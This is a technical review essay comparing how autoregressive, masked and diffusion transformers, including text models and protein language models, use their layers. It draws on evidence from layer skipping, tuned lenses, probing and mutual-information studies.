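In the most closely studied autoregressive models, roughly the first half of the layers builds information that later tokens use, and the second half mostly adjusts the prediction at the current token. The evidence on masked models is harder to compare because it comes mainly from measuring what their hidden states contain. It suggests that these states first lose some information about each word's identity, then recover it near the final layers.

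### The first deletion experiments

Early studies of autoregressive models worked by deleting layers. In 2023, Belrose and colleagues found that only the first layer was crucial. Deleting any other layer barely raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error.

In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) deleted single layers or swapped neighbouring ones in four GPT-2 and four Pythia models, then tested the altered models on a million tokens of text. Deleting the first layer was catastrophic, but after most other changes the models kept 72–95% of their original prediction accuracy. Swapping two middle layers did less harm than deleting one, so the exact order of those layers matters less than having them.

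Lad and colleagues proposed that these models work in four stages. The first layers join neighbouring tokens into words and names, and the layers up to about the middle build features of the text. Many components then combine to turn those features into likely next tokens, and the last layers remove features that add noise to the prediction. Some of the evidence is indirect. For example, attention to the previous five tokens falls with depth, which they interpret as a sign that early layers assemble local context, but Csordás and colleagues point out that it might only mean that later layers attend to a wider range of tokens. Lad and colleagues also describe the boundaries between stages as fuzzy.

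Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, removed blocks of layers from language models. They chose the block whose input and output states pointed in the most similar directions, which was usually deep in the stack, then repaired some of the damage with a little extra training. Accuracy on MMLU stayed nearly flat as they removed more layers, then collapsed to the level of guessing once they had removed 45–55% of the layers in Llama-2 models, 35% in Mistral 7B, 25% in Phi-2 and 20% in Qwen models.

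All of these models are autoregressive, so the share of removable layers can more than double without any change in the objective. Comparing one autoregressive model with one masked model therefore can't establish much about the effect of the objective. The deep layers also had some use in every model. After the repair training, the loss on ordinary text still rose steadily with each layer removed, and removing any layers hurt performance on GSM8K and HellaSwag.

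### Important but independent

Csordás and colleagues investigated what the late layers contribute. They worked mainly with Llama 3.1 70B, which has 80 layers, and took most of their measurements on ten GSM8K problems.

Several measurements change about halfway through the layers. The updates become much smaller relative to the residual stream, especially those from attention. They also begin to strengthen directions already in the stream, whereas most earlier layers tend to weaken them. From about the same depth, logit-lens predictions start to approach the final one, and skipping a layer at earlier tokens barely affects the computation at later ones. In the last few layers, the updates are larger again and have some effect on later tokens.

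Skipping a late layer still changes the prediction at the current token about as much as skipping an early one. Csordás and colleagues conclude that the late layers are important but operate mostly independently of each other.

Suppose that layers 41 to 50 each read the subject's number from the stream, and each adds 0.3 to the score of *leaves* relative to *leave*. Together they give *leaves* a lead of 3, or a probability of 95% if these are the only two options. Skipping layer 45 reduces the lead to 2.7 and the probability to 94%. The other nine layers still make the same updates, so the propagated effect of layer 45 is zero. But skipping all ten layers would reduce the probability to 50%.

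A useless layer would change neither the later updates nor the prediction. The ten layers in this example are useful because of their parameters, but the model could run them in parallel, since none depends on another's result. Layers like these can't carry out a calculation in which each step depends on the previous step's answer, and the ability to do such calculations is the main reason to want a deep model rather than a wide one.

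Csordás and colleagues consider it wasteful to use half the layers to adjust probabilities, since only the top few tokens matter for most tasks. But the autoregressive training loss rewards accurate probabilities for every token, so by that measure this may be a reasonable use of the layers.

The same division appears in the 8B and 405B versions of Llama 3.1, and in the 70B version tuned to follow instructions. It is weaker in Qwen 3 8B and 14B. In Qwen 3 32B, however, the early layers seem to add information without building on what other layers computed at earlier tokens. Integration across tokens starts only around layer 40 of 64, past the middle of the stack, and a single layer appears to move most of the information from earlier tokens to later ones. The late layers still have little effect on future predictions.

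### Harder problems and deeper models

Csordás and colleagues tested whether models solve problems step by step within one pass, in which case harder problems should need later layers. In $(3 + 4) \times 2 - 5$, for example, the model might not need the 5 until it had worked out the product. To check this, they erased the state of one token at a time. In Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, all the tokens of an arithmetic question mattered until about the middle of the stack, and those for later steps did not matter for longer. The Qwen models used more of their layers, but again the number did not depend on the step.

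The depth score did not rise with difficulty either, for maths problems or for questions that require combining a known number of facts. This is some evidence against a large shift towards later layers for harder problems, although the score is coarse and there were only 20 examples at each difficulty level. A written solution also breaks a hard problem into short steps, so the computation needed for each token may not increase much.

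Training can change this behaviour. Csordás and colleagues trained 244-million-parameter autoregressive transformers from scratch on arithmetic and related problems. The models used more of their layers for the answers when the loss left out the question tokens, which are largely unpredictable. Nothing else differed between the two versions. However, the researchers based this result on a few examples they inspected by hand, and leaving out the question tokens made no clear difference when they fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B.

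Csordás and colleagues compared Qwen 2.5 1.5B, which has 28 layers, with the 48-layer 14B model to find out what a deeper model does with its extra layers. For every pair of layers, they trained a linear map to predict the larger model's state from the smaller one's. The best-matching layers were at about the same relative depth, so layer 14 of the small model would correspond roughly to layer 24 of the large one. They conclude that the larger model spreads similar computation over more layers, in smaller steps.

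I find this less conclusive than the skipping results. Both models start from the same tokens and predict the same next token, so I would expect some match by relative depth even if their intermediate computations differed. The best-matching layer can also leave much of the larger model's state unpredicted, and any new computation would be in the unpredicted part. Csordás and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one pair of models. They also found that, among 132 models on a public leaderboard, deeper models scored better even after accounting for width, so extra layers seem to help whatever they do.

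### Guess, then refine

Gupta and colleagues asked at which layer the model's final choice of token becomes readable. In their "guess-then-refine" account, the tuned lens finds common tokens at early layers, and most of these change by the last layer. When the first layer's guess was a token outside the thousand most common, it changed almost every time.

The table gives the approximate layer at which the eventual token first reached the top rank, averaged over many prompts. Both models have 32 layers.

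| Token | Pythia-6.9B | Llama3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Determiners, such as *the* | 5 | 5 |
| Nouns, verbs and adjectives | about 20 | about 20 |
| Fact that takes one token | 15 | 20 |
| First token of a longer fact | 25 | 25 |

In Pythia-6.9B, the first token of a three-token fact reached the top rank at around layer 27, the second at around layer 20 and the third at around layer 12. Gupta and colleagues interpret this as the model using more depth for harder predictions.

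Part of the early success with *the* is probably luck. If the lens ranks *the* first at layer 5 for most prompts, it will be right whenever the model's final prediction is *the*, whether or not the early layers have computed that prediction. The figures for facts include only correct answers. When the models recalled a wrong fact, the first token of a multi-token answer no longer took more layers than a one-token answer.

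The account also depends on using the tuned lens. The logit lens showed the opposite pattern, with mostly rare top tokens in the early layers. Gupta and colleagues attribute this to the logit lens decoding early states poorly. To check whether training had biased the tuned lens towards common tokens, they retrained it on Pythia-6.9B with the weight of *the* in the loss cut to a thousandth. *The* was still the second most common top token in the early layers. This is fairly good evidence that the pattern is not purely a training artefact, although the test covered only one token.

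The test with states copied from sentiment questions worked less well in Llama3-8B than in the other three models. The lens placed the change too late because near misses, such as *neutral* or a lower-case letter, took up places among the top tokens.

Csordás and colleagues found that depth use did not vary with difficulty, but Gupta and colleagues found that it did. Both can be right because the findings concern different things. A token can reach the top rank at layer 5 while the remaining 27 layers continue to adjust its probability, so those layers still matter by the skipping measure.

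### Masked models lose a word and rebuild it

*The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer* (Voita, Sennrich and Titov, 2019) is the oldest comparison of the two objectives in this group of studies and the most closely matched. It covers six-layer transformers trained on translation, left-to-right prediction and masked prediction, all with the same layer design, starting weights and source text. The models still differed in the direction of attention, and the masked model trained for a million steps while the others trained until they converged.

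Voita and colleagues estimated how much each layer's state reveals about the token at that position. They took 5 million states belonging to the 1,000 most common tokens, sorted them into 10,000 clusters of similar states, and computed the *mutual information* between the cluster $C$ and the token $X$:

$$I(C;X) = \sum_{c,x} p(c,x)\,\log_2 \frac{p(c,x)}{p(c)\,p(x)}$$

Suppose there are only two tokens, *leaves* and *sails*, and they are equally common. If every cluster contains just one of them, the cluster determines the token and the mutual information is 1 bit. The mutual information falls to 0.53 bits if every cluster is a 90–10 mixture, and to zero if every cluster is an even mixture.

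Information about the input token fell steadily with depth in the left-to-right model. It fell much less sharply in the translation model, presumably because translation depends on exactly which word is in the input. In the masked model, it fell at first and then recovered in the top two layers.

Voita and colleagues ran a second test on tokens they had replaced at random. If *green* replaces *leaves* in the ferry sentence, the masked model should predict *leaves*. Information about the wrong token fell with depth, while information about the correct one rose. In the left-to-right model, information about the current token similarly fell as information about the next one rose.

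Information about the context changed in a similar way. In the left-to-right model, the states gradually stopped reflecting the previous word and began to reflect the next one. In the masked model, information about both neighbours grew until the second layer and then declined. Voita and colleagues describe this as two stages, encoding the context and then reconstructing the token. They found the same patterns with different starting weights, two language pairs, and between 2.5 and 38 million sentence pairs.

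Here, "lost" means that word identity stops dominating the states, not necessarily that the model has erased it. Clustering groups states by their overall distance, so a word's identity can disappear from the clusters while a probe could still recover it from a direction that contributes little to that distance.

The recovery near the top may also depend on how BERT-style training treats the tokens chosen for prediction. Voita and colleagues first saw the recovery in sentences with no blanks. BERT-style training leaves some of the chosen tokens unchanged and replaces others with random ones, so the model has to predict the right word at positions where the visible word may be wrong. If training used only blanks, the loss would not include visible words, and there might be less pressure on the model to rebuild them. Voita and colleagues did not test this.

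Voita and colleagues tested a related effect of corrupted input. They stopped all other tokens from attending to a chosen token at one layer and measured how much the other tokens' states changed. In the left-to-right model, rare words had an extreme influence at every layer, but in the masked model they were not the most influential in the lower layers. When the left-to-right and translation models were retrained with 10% of their input tokens replaced at random, the extreme influence of rare words disappeared. This difference between the original models therefore seems to have come from the masked model's corrupted input rather than from its training to predict hidden words.

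### How quickly does a blank acquire a word?

*Mask More and Mask Later* (Liao, Thulke and colleagues, 2022) applied the same mutual-information measure to masked tokens. Its main baseline was a 24-layer BERT-style model trained with 40% of its tokens masked. Most of the information about the missing token appeared within the first few layers, and the remaining layers gradually added more.

This need not contradict the late rebuilding that Voita and colleagues found. A visible word starts with its identity and can lose it, but a blank starts with no information about the word, so that information can only grow. The models also differ in depth and masking rate. Liao and colleagues measured only the 1,000 most common tokens, which are probably the easiest to guess, so rarer words may take more layers.

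Liao and colleagues then trained models whose first 24 layers processed only the visible words. The blanks were added only in the last two layers, which were narrower. After the first of these two layers, the blanks held about as much information about the missing words as the ordinary model's blanks did after its last layer.

In this design, early layers don't have to run at the blanks for the model to recover common words. They still have to run at the visible words, which supply the context. The change worsened perplexity on the hidden words from 7.8 to about 9.5, but the average score on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks, was 85.0 for both the ordinary model and the better of the two new designs. That new design also needed about a quarter less computation to train. Because Liao and colleagues trained the new models from scratch, the experiment shows what a masked model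 can be trained to work without, which may differ from what an ordinary one uses.

### Changing the target without changing the attention

Alajrami and Aletras (2022), in *How does the pre-training objective affect what large language models learn*, kept two-way attention fixed while changing the objective. They trained 12-layer BERT models on five different tasks:

- The standard masked task, predicting hidden words.
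- Detecting words that had been shuffled or replaced at random.
- Predicting only the first character of a hidden word.
- Predicting an arbitrary number from 0 to 4, computed from the hidden word's character codes.
- Predicting a random number from 0 to 4, which has no connection with the word.

Alajrami and Aletras then trained probes for nine properties at every layer. For whether the subject is singular or plural, accuracy at the best layer was 87.4% for the model trained on the standard task and 89.1% for the model trained to predict the arbitrary number. The model trained to predict random numbers still reached 74.3%, compared with 67.4% for an untrained BERT in earlier work. Alajrami and Aletras suggest that training data and model size may matter more than the objective.

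That conclusion is about the best layer, but the training objective had a larger effect on where information appeared. The table shows how accurately, in per cent, probes detected whether two neighbouring words in a sentence had been swapped. Guessing gives 50%.

| Layer | Hidden word | Shuffled or replaced | First character | Arbitrary number | Random number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 56.6 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
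| 6 | 60.0 | 83.3 | 50.0 | 69.6 | 50.0 |
| 9 | 81.4 | 89.5 | 82.4 | 81.7 | 67.0 |
| 12 | 82.3 | 91.3 | 83.3 | 82.4 | 68.4 |

The model trained to detect shuffled words had most of this information by layer 6, which makes sense because its training task was similar. The standard model and the first-character model had little or none at that depth, but by layer 9 they were almost equal.

The models also differed in what information their later layers lost. With the standard task, probe accuracy for sentence length fell from 96.0% at layer 2 to 73.9% at layer 12. With the other four tasks, it was still between 86% and 94% at the last layer. Perhaps the standard model's top layers have less room for properties like sentence length because that model must predict one of tens of thousands of words, while the other tasks have at most 29 possible answers.

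The comparison has two weaknesses. Alajrami and Aletras used a learning rate 20 times lower for the random task than for the standard one, so some of the differences may not come from the targets. They also probed only the special token at the start of each sentence, so an accuracy of 50% at layer 6 could mean that the model had not yet detected the swap, or that it had detected it at the swapped words but had not moved the information to the first token.

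### Are the middle layers a bottleneck?

*Layer by Layer* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2025) tested each layer's states as general-purpose summaries of text on 32 tasks, such as classification and clustering. In nearly every task, some intermediate layer did better than the last one. The average improvement ranged from 2% to 16%, and the best layer was often near the middle. The paper reports this pattern for every architecture tested, including BERT, so it doesn't distinguish autoregressive from masked training. A last layer that has specialised in predicting words can be a poor summary of the text under either objective.

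They did find a difference in how widely the states of a text's tokens spread out. Their measure is an entropy,

$$S = -\sum_i \lambda_i \ln \lambda_i,$$

where $\lambda_i$ is the share of the states' total squared length that lies along the $i$-th of a set of perpendicular directions. The entropy is zero if all the states lie along one line, and high if they spread evenly over many directions. In Pythia-410M, it dropped sharply in the middle layers, while in BERT-base it stayed high throughout. Skean and colleagues attribute the drop to autoregressive training, which they argue makes the model discard details in the middle of the stack.

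Pythia-410M and BERT-base also differ in depth, training data and the placement of normalisation, so comparing this pair alone can't isolate the effect of the objective. Image models provide some support for such an effect. An autoregressive image transformer showed the same dip, with its best accuracy in the middle layers. In four image models trained in other ways, two of which reconstructed hidden patches, accuracy rose all the way to the last layer. These models also differ in many other respects. Skean and colleagues also examined two versions of Llama 3 converted to two-way attention. Entropy was higher than in the original in one version and lower in the other, so changing the attention had no consistent effect.

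The entropy could dip even if the model has discarded nothing. Suppose a text has 100 tokens whose states are perpendicular and all have length 10. The entropy is $\ln 100 \approx 4.6$. If one token's state grows to length 1,000, that token accounts for 99% of the total squared length and the entropy falls to 0.1, although the other 99 states have not changed. As with the cosine, a few very large states or channels could distort the result, and recomputing the entropy without them would show how much of the dip remains.

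### What differs, and what remains unmatched

The two objectives differ most clearly in what they require of the last layers. A left-to-right model must predict the next token, while a BERT-style masked model must predict the token at the same position, so its top layers recover information about that token's identity that had weakened in the middle layers. Each task therefore requires some change in the states near the top, and a difference in shape between the two profiles doesn't show that one model uses its depth better.

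We can't tell from these studies whether layers depend on each other to the same extent in autoregressive and masked models. Csordás and colleagues skipped layers only in autoregressive models, and Gupta and colleagues applied the tuned lens only to autoregressive models. Voita and colleagues used the same intervention under both objectives, but they hid a token from the others rather than removing a layer. Lad and colleagues cite earlier work in which BERT-style models kept most of their performance without their final layers. Those layers are redundant as measured by task performance, whereas late layers in Llama 3.1 70B still matter for the current prediction but have little effect on later tokens, so the two results aren't equivalent.

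The models also differ greatly in size. The masked text models here have between 6 and 24 layers, and most follow a design from 2018, while Llama 3.1 70B has 80 layers and was trained on far more data. A closer test would apply the same layer skipping to masked and autoregressive models of similar size. Siji and colleagues came close to doing this with protein models.

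## Do autoregressive, masked and diffusion protein models use depth alike?

Protein models trained under the three objectives use depth in broadly similar ways. The 26 models that Siji and colleagues studied had weak late layers under all three, and the masked and diffusion models also had a weak region near the input. But the diffusion models started from masked ones, so the resemblance between those two groups is weaker evidence than it would be if they had been trained independently.

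### A language with 20 letters

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape. The order of the amino acids largely determines the shape, and therefore what the protein does. There are 20 standard amino acids, each with a one-letter code, so biologists can write a protein as a string such as MKTVRQERLK. A *protein language model* is a transformer trained on millions of these strings, with one token per amino acid. It learns to predict the next amino acid or to fill in hidden ones, as a text model does with words.

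The small alphabet raises the chance level of *top-1 agreement*, the share of positions where a layer's most likely amino acid matches the final layer's. Two random choices from 20 amino acids match 5% of the time, whereas chance matches are negligible in text models. The chance level is higher still if the model predicts some amino acids more often than others. For example, if its final prediction is leucine at 20% of masked positions, a readout that always predicts leucine, whatever the protein, would agree 20% of the time. A tuned lens could learn to do something like this.

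KL divergence also has a different scale in protein models than in text models. A readout that gives all 20 amino-acid letters equal probability is at most $\log_2 20 \approx 4.3$ bits from the final prediction, compared with 16.6 bits for a text model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens.

### Seven families

| Family | Objective | Models | Parameters | Distinguishing feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
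| ESM2 | Masked | 6 | 8M to 15B | Widely used baseline |
| Profluent-E1 | Masked | 3 | 150M to 600M | Can also read related proteins |
| ESM3 | Masked | 1 | 1.4B | Sequence, structure and function |
| DPLM | Diffusion | 3 | 150M to 3B | Sequence only |
| DPLM2 | Diffusion | 3 | 150M to 3B | Sequence and structure |
| ProGen2 | Autoregressive | 4 | up to 6.4B | Sequence only |
| ProGen3 | Autoregressive | 6 | 112M to 3B | Mixture of experts |

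ESM3 is only loosely a masked model. *Simulating 500 million years of evolution with a language model* (Hayes et al., 2025) describes a model that can both generate and analyse proteins. Hayes and colleagues drew the masking rate from a distribution with a mean of 25% for 80% of training examples, and uniformly for the other 20%. The average rate is 30%, but some training proteins are heavily masked, as they are when training a diffusion model.

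Siji and colleagues ran the skipping and tuned-lens measurements on 40 proteins sampled from UniRef50, a large database that groups similar sequences. They tested task performance on the 217 experiments in ProteinGym, and used 50 proteins with known structures to study ESM3 and DPLM2 further.

They compare models of different sizes within each family but leave comparisons between families out of scope, because the families were trained on different data and different amounts of it. Their results are therefore better evidence that a pattern appears in several families than that it is stronger in one family than in another.

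### Late layers have little effect on other positions

Siji and colleagues measured propagated effects by skipping each layer at some positions and recording how later layers' updates changed at other positions. In ESM2, skipping a late layer had a relatively weak effect even in the 35-million-parameter model. The contrast with early layers became clear at 150 million parameters and grew with scale. In the 15-billion-parameter model, a large share of the layers in the second half could each be skipped individually with little effect on later layers.

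DPLM and ProGen2 showed the same pattern even in their smallest versions, and it became clearer in larger ones. DPLM2 showed it at every size. Profluent-E1 broadly followed it too, although its most influential layers were arranged somewhat differently. Weak late layers also tended to have high CKA with one another, so the similarities between tokens changed little across them.

The weak regions are more convincing than the strong ones because each reported value is a maximum. A small maximum means that no measured position in any of the 40 proteins responded much, whereas a large one could come from a single amino acid in a single protein.

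The autoregressive maxima are also taken over more positions. In a protein of 200 amino acids, they cover 100 positions if the split falls halfway, compared with about 15 for an average draw in the two-way version. This difference alone could make the autoregressive values higher.

Siji and colleagues also recorded how much skipping a layer at some positions changed the output at the others. The effect declined with depth in DPLM, DPLM2 and Profluent-E1, and especially clearly in the two ProGen families. In ESM2 it trended downward with small fluctuations. The set-up guarantees some decline, because skipping the last layer can't affect other positions.

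The output measurement also can't show whether skipping a late layer at one position changes the output at that same position, because Siji and colleagues measured outputs only at positions where the layer still ran. Late layers in protein models could still matter in this way, as they do in Llama 3.1 70B.

### A second weak region near the input

In ESM2, ESM3, Profluent-E1, DPLM and DPLM2, some early layers also had weak propagated effects. Siji and colleagues suggest that these layers may refine features at each position that affect other positions only at a later stage. They relate this to the stages Lad and colleagues proposed for text models, but leave the idea for future work.

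If they are right, the early layers are not redundant. Suppose an early layer computes that an amino acid is likely to be on the protein's surface, and other positions use this information only in much later layers. Most of the layers in between would behave normally without it, even though the model needs it. The output measurements partly fit this account, because skipping an early layer in DPLM, DPLM2 and Profluent-E1 generally changed the output more than skipping a late one.

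The early region is probably real rather than a product of the measurement, although Siji and colleagues used a different version of layer skipping for the autoregressive models, which lack the region. The version for two-way attention may understate effects, but it would probably do so for most layers rather than produce a dip in one part of the stack. The early region also appears in the CKA comparisons, which involve no skipping. Random-position skipping in ProGen2 would be a useful further check. Comparing the model families can't separate the effect of the training objective from that of the attention type, because all five families with the early region have two-way attention and both ProGen families have causal attention.

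### Does the prediction settle early?

Siji and colleagues trained tuned lenses on 435,458 proteins that did not include the 40 test proteins. In every family, the KL divergence from the final prediction fell towards the last layers, though in many models it changed little at first. Top-1 agreement was often fairly high in early layers and stayed fairly stable through much of the stack. They conclude that the leading amino acid is often fixed well before the last layer, and that later layers mainly adjust the model's confidence.

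This describes the larger ESM2 models less well. Their biggest gains in top-1 agreement came in the final layers, so those layers do change which amino acid ranks first at some positions. High agreement near the input is also hard to interpret, because some of it can come from a lens favouring common amino acids. Comparing each layer with a readout that always gives the model's most common answer would show how much of the agreement depends on the particular protein.

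Siji and colleagues also trained the lenses for wider models longer, using 250 steps for models with fewer than 1,000 channels in the residual stream and up to 750 for models with more than 2,000. This was sensible because wider models need larger translators, but differences between model sizes may partly reflect how well each lens was trained.

### Testing each layer on real mutations

ProteinGym tests models against experimental measurements instead of their own final predictions. Its 217 experiments measured how changing one or more of a protein's amino acids affected properties such as stability. They cover millions of altered sequences, or *variants*. The model must rank the variants in each experiment without training on the measurements.

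Siji and colleagues took a prediction from each layer and used it to score the variants. For the masked and diffusion models, they masked each changed position and compared the probabilities of the new and original amino acids. The score from layer $\ell$ is

$$s_\ell = \sum_{i \in M} \left[\log p_\ell(x_i^{\mathrm{new}}) - \log p_\ell(x_i^{\mathrm{original}})\right],$$

where $M$ is the set of changed positions. Suppose a variant replaces leucine with proline, and layer 20 gives leucine a probability of 0.30 and proline 0.003. The score is $\ln(0.003/0.30) \approx -4.6$, so layer 20 predicts a harmful change. If a second change in the same variant scores −0.7, the total is −5.3. For the autoregressive models, they used the ratio between the likelihoods of the altered and original sequences.

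They then computed the Spearman correlation between the scores and the measurements. The correlation is 1 if both rank the variants in the same order and about 0 if the rankings are unrelated. The table shows how the average correlation over all 217 experiments changed with depth.

| Family | Change in performance with depth |
|---|---|
| ESM2 | Fairly steady improvement in smaller models; from 650M, strong by the middle layers, then small gains |
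| Profluent-E1 | Most gains before the last 40% of layers, at every size |
| ESM3 | Nearly flat for the first 60% of layers, then most of the gains |
| DPLM and DPLM2 | Slight levelling off at 150M, clearer in larger models |
| ProGen2 | A plateau from the medium size; little change after about halfway in the two largest |
| ProGen3 | Steadier improvement and a less pronounced plateau |

Siji and colleagues also report that the first half of the layers added little in ESM2 at any size. For this to be consistent with the strong performance of the middle layers in the larger models, much of the improvement must fall in a fairly narrow band around the midpoint. In some models, an intermediate layer did worse than a shallower one before performance recovered. Most types of experiment followed the average pattern, and the plateau was even clearer in stability experiments.

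The late plateaus are more convincing than the flat starts. Siji and colleagues applied each model's standard output head to the intermediate layers, as the logit lens does. A middle layer that ranks variants almost as well as the last one must already contain the useful information in a form the output head can decode. But an early layer may rank them badly because the output head can't decode what it contains, which could be tested with a tuned lens.

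A plateau also means only that later layers don't improve results on this task. They may still make amino-acid probabilities more accurate without changing the order of the variants, and the correlation depends only on that order. The more accurate probabilities would still lower the training loss.

### Why is ESM3 different?

ESM3 gets less from its early layers than the other models do. The version in the study has 48 layers, so the flat part of its ProteinGym curve covers about 29 of them. Skipping a layer in the first half changed later computation relatively little, and skipping layers around the middle had the greatest effect on the output. ESM3 also has a weak late region, but its boundary is less distinct. The general pattern held when Siji and colleagues gave the model only a protein's structure, or both sequence and structure.

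They suggest that ESM3 uses its early layers to bring sequence and structure into a common representation. They ran the model on the same 50 proteins, once with only sequence as input and once with only structure, and computed the cosine similarity between the two representations at every pair of layers. The similarity was high throughout roughly the first 60% of the stack, then dropped sharply at about the depth where layers began to contribute more to ProteinGym performance and to later computation.

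The match in depth makes the explanation plausible but doesn't establish it. If the early layers were aligning the two kinds of input, the similarity between the inputs' representations should start low and rise. Siji and colleagues instead describe it as high across the first 60% of layers, which could mean that the representations were already similar before the first layer.

Cosine similarity can also be high because two states share a large component unrelated to the protein. Hayes and colleagues describe one possible source in ESM3, which adds together a vector for each kind of input before the first layer. In normal use, the inputs for structural confidence have fixed values, so they add the same vector every time. If that vector or another shared component is large, the two representations would look alike even for unrelated proteins. Comparing one protein's sequence with another protein's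 structure would test this.

In DPLM2, sequence and structure representations were similar more uniformly across depth, especially in the largest model, yet the early and middle layers had strong propagated effects. High similarity therefore doesn't imply that a layer contributes little. Siji and colleagues point out that DPLM2 starts from a trained sequence model and uses one tokeniser and one output head for both kinds of data, whereas ESM3 has a separate tokeniser and output head for each.

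Alignment also can't explain every weak early layer, because ESM2, DPLM and Profluent-E1 have such layers without using structure. A direct test would be to train ESM3's architecture on sequences alone and see whether its long, weak early region remains.

Depth still seems to have been worthwhile. When the developers, Hayes and colleagues, varied the ratio of width to depth, they found that depth helped more, and they built larger versions with 96 and 216 layers. Only the 48-layer model is public, so Siji and colleagues could not test whether the early region grows with scale. A layer that looks weak in a finished model may have helped during training, or may have effects that these measurements miss.

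### ProGen3 and mixtures of experts

In ProGen3, late layers also had weak propagated effects, but the difference from early layers did not increase as the models grew. ProGen3 is a *mixture-of-experts* model, which means each layer has several feed-forward networks, called experts, and uses only some of them for each token. A model can therefore gain parameters without using all of them at every position.

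Siji and colleagues connect the result with work by Muhtar and colleagues, who found that text models with sparser computation tended to make better use of their layers. Muhtar and colleagues first trained ordinary models that differed only in depth. They tested whether a layer was useful by replacing it with a linear map, and found 13 useful layers in a 16-layer model, 15 in a 24-layer model and 18 in a 32-layer model. Doubling the depth from 16 to 32 layers added only five useful layers, although the deepest model had the lowest prediction error.

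Muhtar and colleagues attribute the weakness of late layers to the growth of the residual stream in pre-norm models. Sparse computation can slow this growth, which leaves late updates larger relative to the stream. The researchers derive an upper limit on the growth and show that this limit falls as fewer connections are active, but they call the calculation a simplified model, not a faithful description of a transformer. Their experiments also included mixture-of-experts models at two sizes, alongside dense counterparts.

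This may be what happens in ProGen3, but nobody has tested it there. ProGen3 and ProGen2 were also trained on different data, and the largest ProGen3 model has 3 billion parameters, compared with 6.4 billion for ProGen2. Parameter count is an uncertain guide to depth in a mixture-of-experts model, because extra parameters can go into experts instead of layers. Training a dense version of ProGen3 on the same data and with the same number of layers would isolate the effect of the experts.

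### The diffusion models began as masked models

Neither diffusion family in the study learned from the diffusion objective alone. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion Language Models Are Versatile Protein Learners*, report that the loss often spiked when they trained DPLM from scratch. They suspect the spikes came from heavily masked examples, which may be too hard early in training.

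They solved this by starting from a trained masked model, either their own or the published ESM2, and continuing training with the diffusion objective. DPLM also uses ESM2's architecture and training database, UniRef50. DPLM2 in turn starts from DPLM. To preserve what DPLM had learned about sequences, *DPLM-2* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) limited how far its weights could move by using LoRA, which trains small additional matrices while leaving the original weights fixed.

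The study therefore can't show whether ESM2, DPLM and DPLM2 are similar because masked and diffusion training lead to similar depth profiles, or because diffusion training left much of an existing profile unchanged. It provides separate evidence about autoregressive and masked training, but not about diffusion training.

Diffusion training improved DPLM on at least one task. After fine-tuning to predict whether two human proteins interact, the 650-million-parameter DPLM was 86.4% accurate, compared with 84.8% for ESM2 of the same size. But a model can improve on a task without changing how it divides work between its layers.

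Wang and colleagues (2024) trained models that could support a better comparison. By limiting gradient size and training for 300,000 steps, they got a DPLM trained from scratch to perform comparably. They also trained a 650-million-parameter autoregressive model with DPLM's architecture but causal attention. Measuring these two models and the ESM2 model of the same size would compare all three objectives on nearly the same architecture. Differences in quality would still complicate the result, since the autoregressive model reached only 68.5% on the interaction task.

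## Do diffusion language models leave their early layers redundant?

LLaDA 8B keeps most of its accuracy on school maths when researchers skip several of its early layers, though it probably needs the first one. Nie and colleagues trained it from scratch with the diffusion objective, so unlike DPLM it can't have inherited its depth profile from a masked model. Autoregressive text models usually show roughly the reverse pattern, and their late layers tend to be the easiest to remove. But the evidence for redundant early layers combines cosine similarity, layer skipping and weight pruning, which measure different things, and nearly all of it comes from this one model.

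### From similar states to skipped layers

In *A Comparative analysis of Layer-wise Representational Capacity in AR and Diffusion LLMs*, Goel, Garrepalli and colleagues (2026) compared the diffusion models LLaDA and Dream-7B with the autoregressive model Qwen2.5-7B. Dream's developers had converted it from Qwen2.5. For each layer, the researchers computed the cosine similarity between the hidden states before and after it, averaged over tokens and prompts. In LLaDA, the similarity stays above 0.95 across a plateau of early layers, then falls in later ones. This profile looks much the same at every denoising step. Dream's profile closely follows Qwen's, not LLaDA's.

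Goel and colleagues took the plateau as a sign that LLaDA could do without some of those layers, and tested this by skipping layers without retraining. To choose which layers to skip, they ranked them by cosine, highest first, then worked down the list, choosing each layer unless they had already chosen one of its neighbours. Suppose the cosines for layers 4 to 8 are 0.97, 0.99, 0.98, 0.96 and 0.95, and they want to skip two layers. They would choose layer 5, pass over layers 6 and 4 because they are its neighbours, and choose layer 7. When they skipped six layers in LLaDA, most were in the first 40–60% of the stack.

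The published algorithm computes the cosines only at the prompt tokens, which are always visible, so it finds layers that barely change visible words. Such a layer could still make large changes at the blanks, where LLaDA produces its answer. The accuracy figures are therefore more informative than the plateau. The table shows GSM8K accuracy in per cent.

| Layers skipped | LLaDA Instruct (32 layers) | Dream base (28) | Dream Instruct (28) | Qwen2.5 (28) |
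|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 79 | 74 | 80 | 21 |
| 2 | 75 | 75 | 73 | 10 |
| 4 | 74 | 50 | 14 | 5 |
| 5 | 74 | 41 | 3 | 4 |
| 6 | 74 | 16 | 3 | not reported |
| 7 | 82 | 1 | 0 | not reported |

LLaDA's five-point drop with six layers missing could be partly chance. Goel and colleagues say they used 100 samples for MATH-500, a set of harder maths problems. If they used the same number for GSM8K, a score of 79% has a standard error of about four points. LLaDA got its best score, 82%, with seven layers missing.

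Code generation was more sensitive to skipped layers. On HumanEval, a set of short Python tasks, LLaDA's score fell from 53% to 44% with six layers skipped and to 32% with eight. With eight layers skipped, it still scored 74% on GSM8K.

### How fair is the comparison with Qwen?

Qwen's full-depth score of 21% is suspiciously low. An earlier version of the paper gave 62% at full depth and 4% with six layers skipped. Even 62% looks too low, because the previous generation's Qwen2-7B-Instruct scored 85.7% on GSM8K, according to the *Qwen2.5-Math Technical Report* (2024). The *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) gives 75.5% on MATH and 84.8% on HumanEval for the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, while Goel and colleagues measured 7% on the 500-problem subset of MATH and 46% on HumanEval.

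They list both the base and the instruction-tuned Qwen among their models but don't say which one produced these scores. A base model would do worse, but Dream's base version, which started from Qwen's weights, reached 74% on GSM8K. The prompt or the method of extracting answers may have suited Qwen badly. If so, skipping layers could lower its score by making the answers harder to extract, even when the arithmetic was still right.

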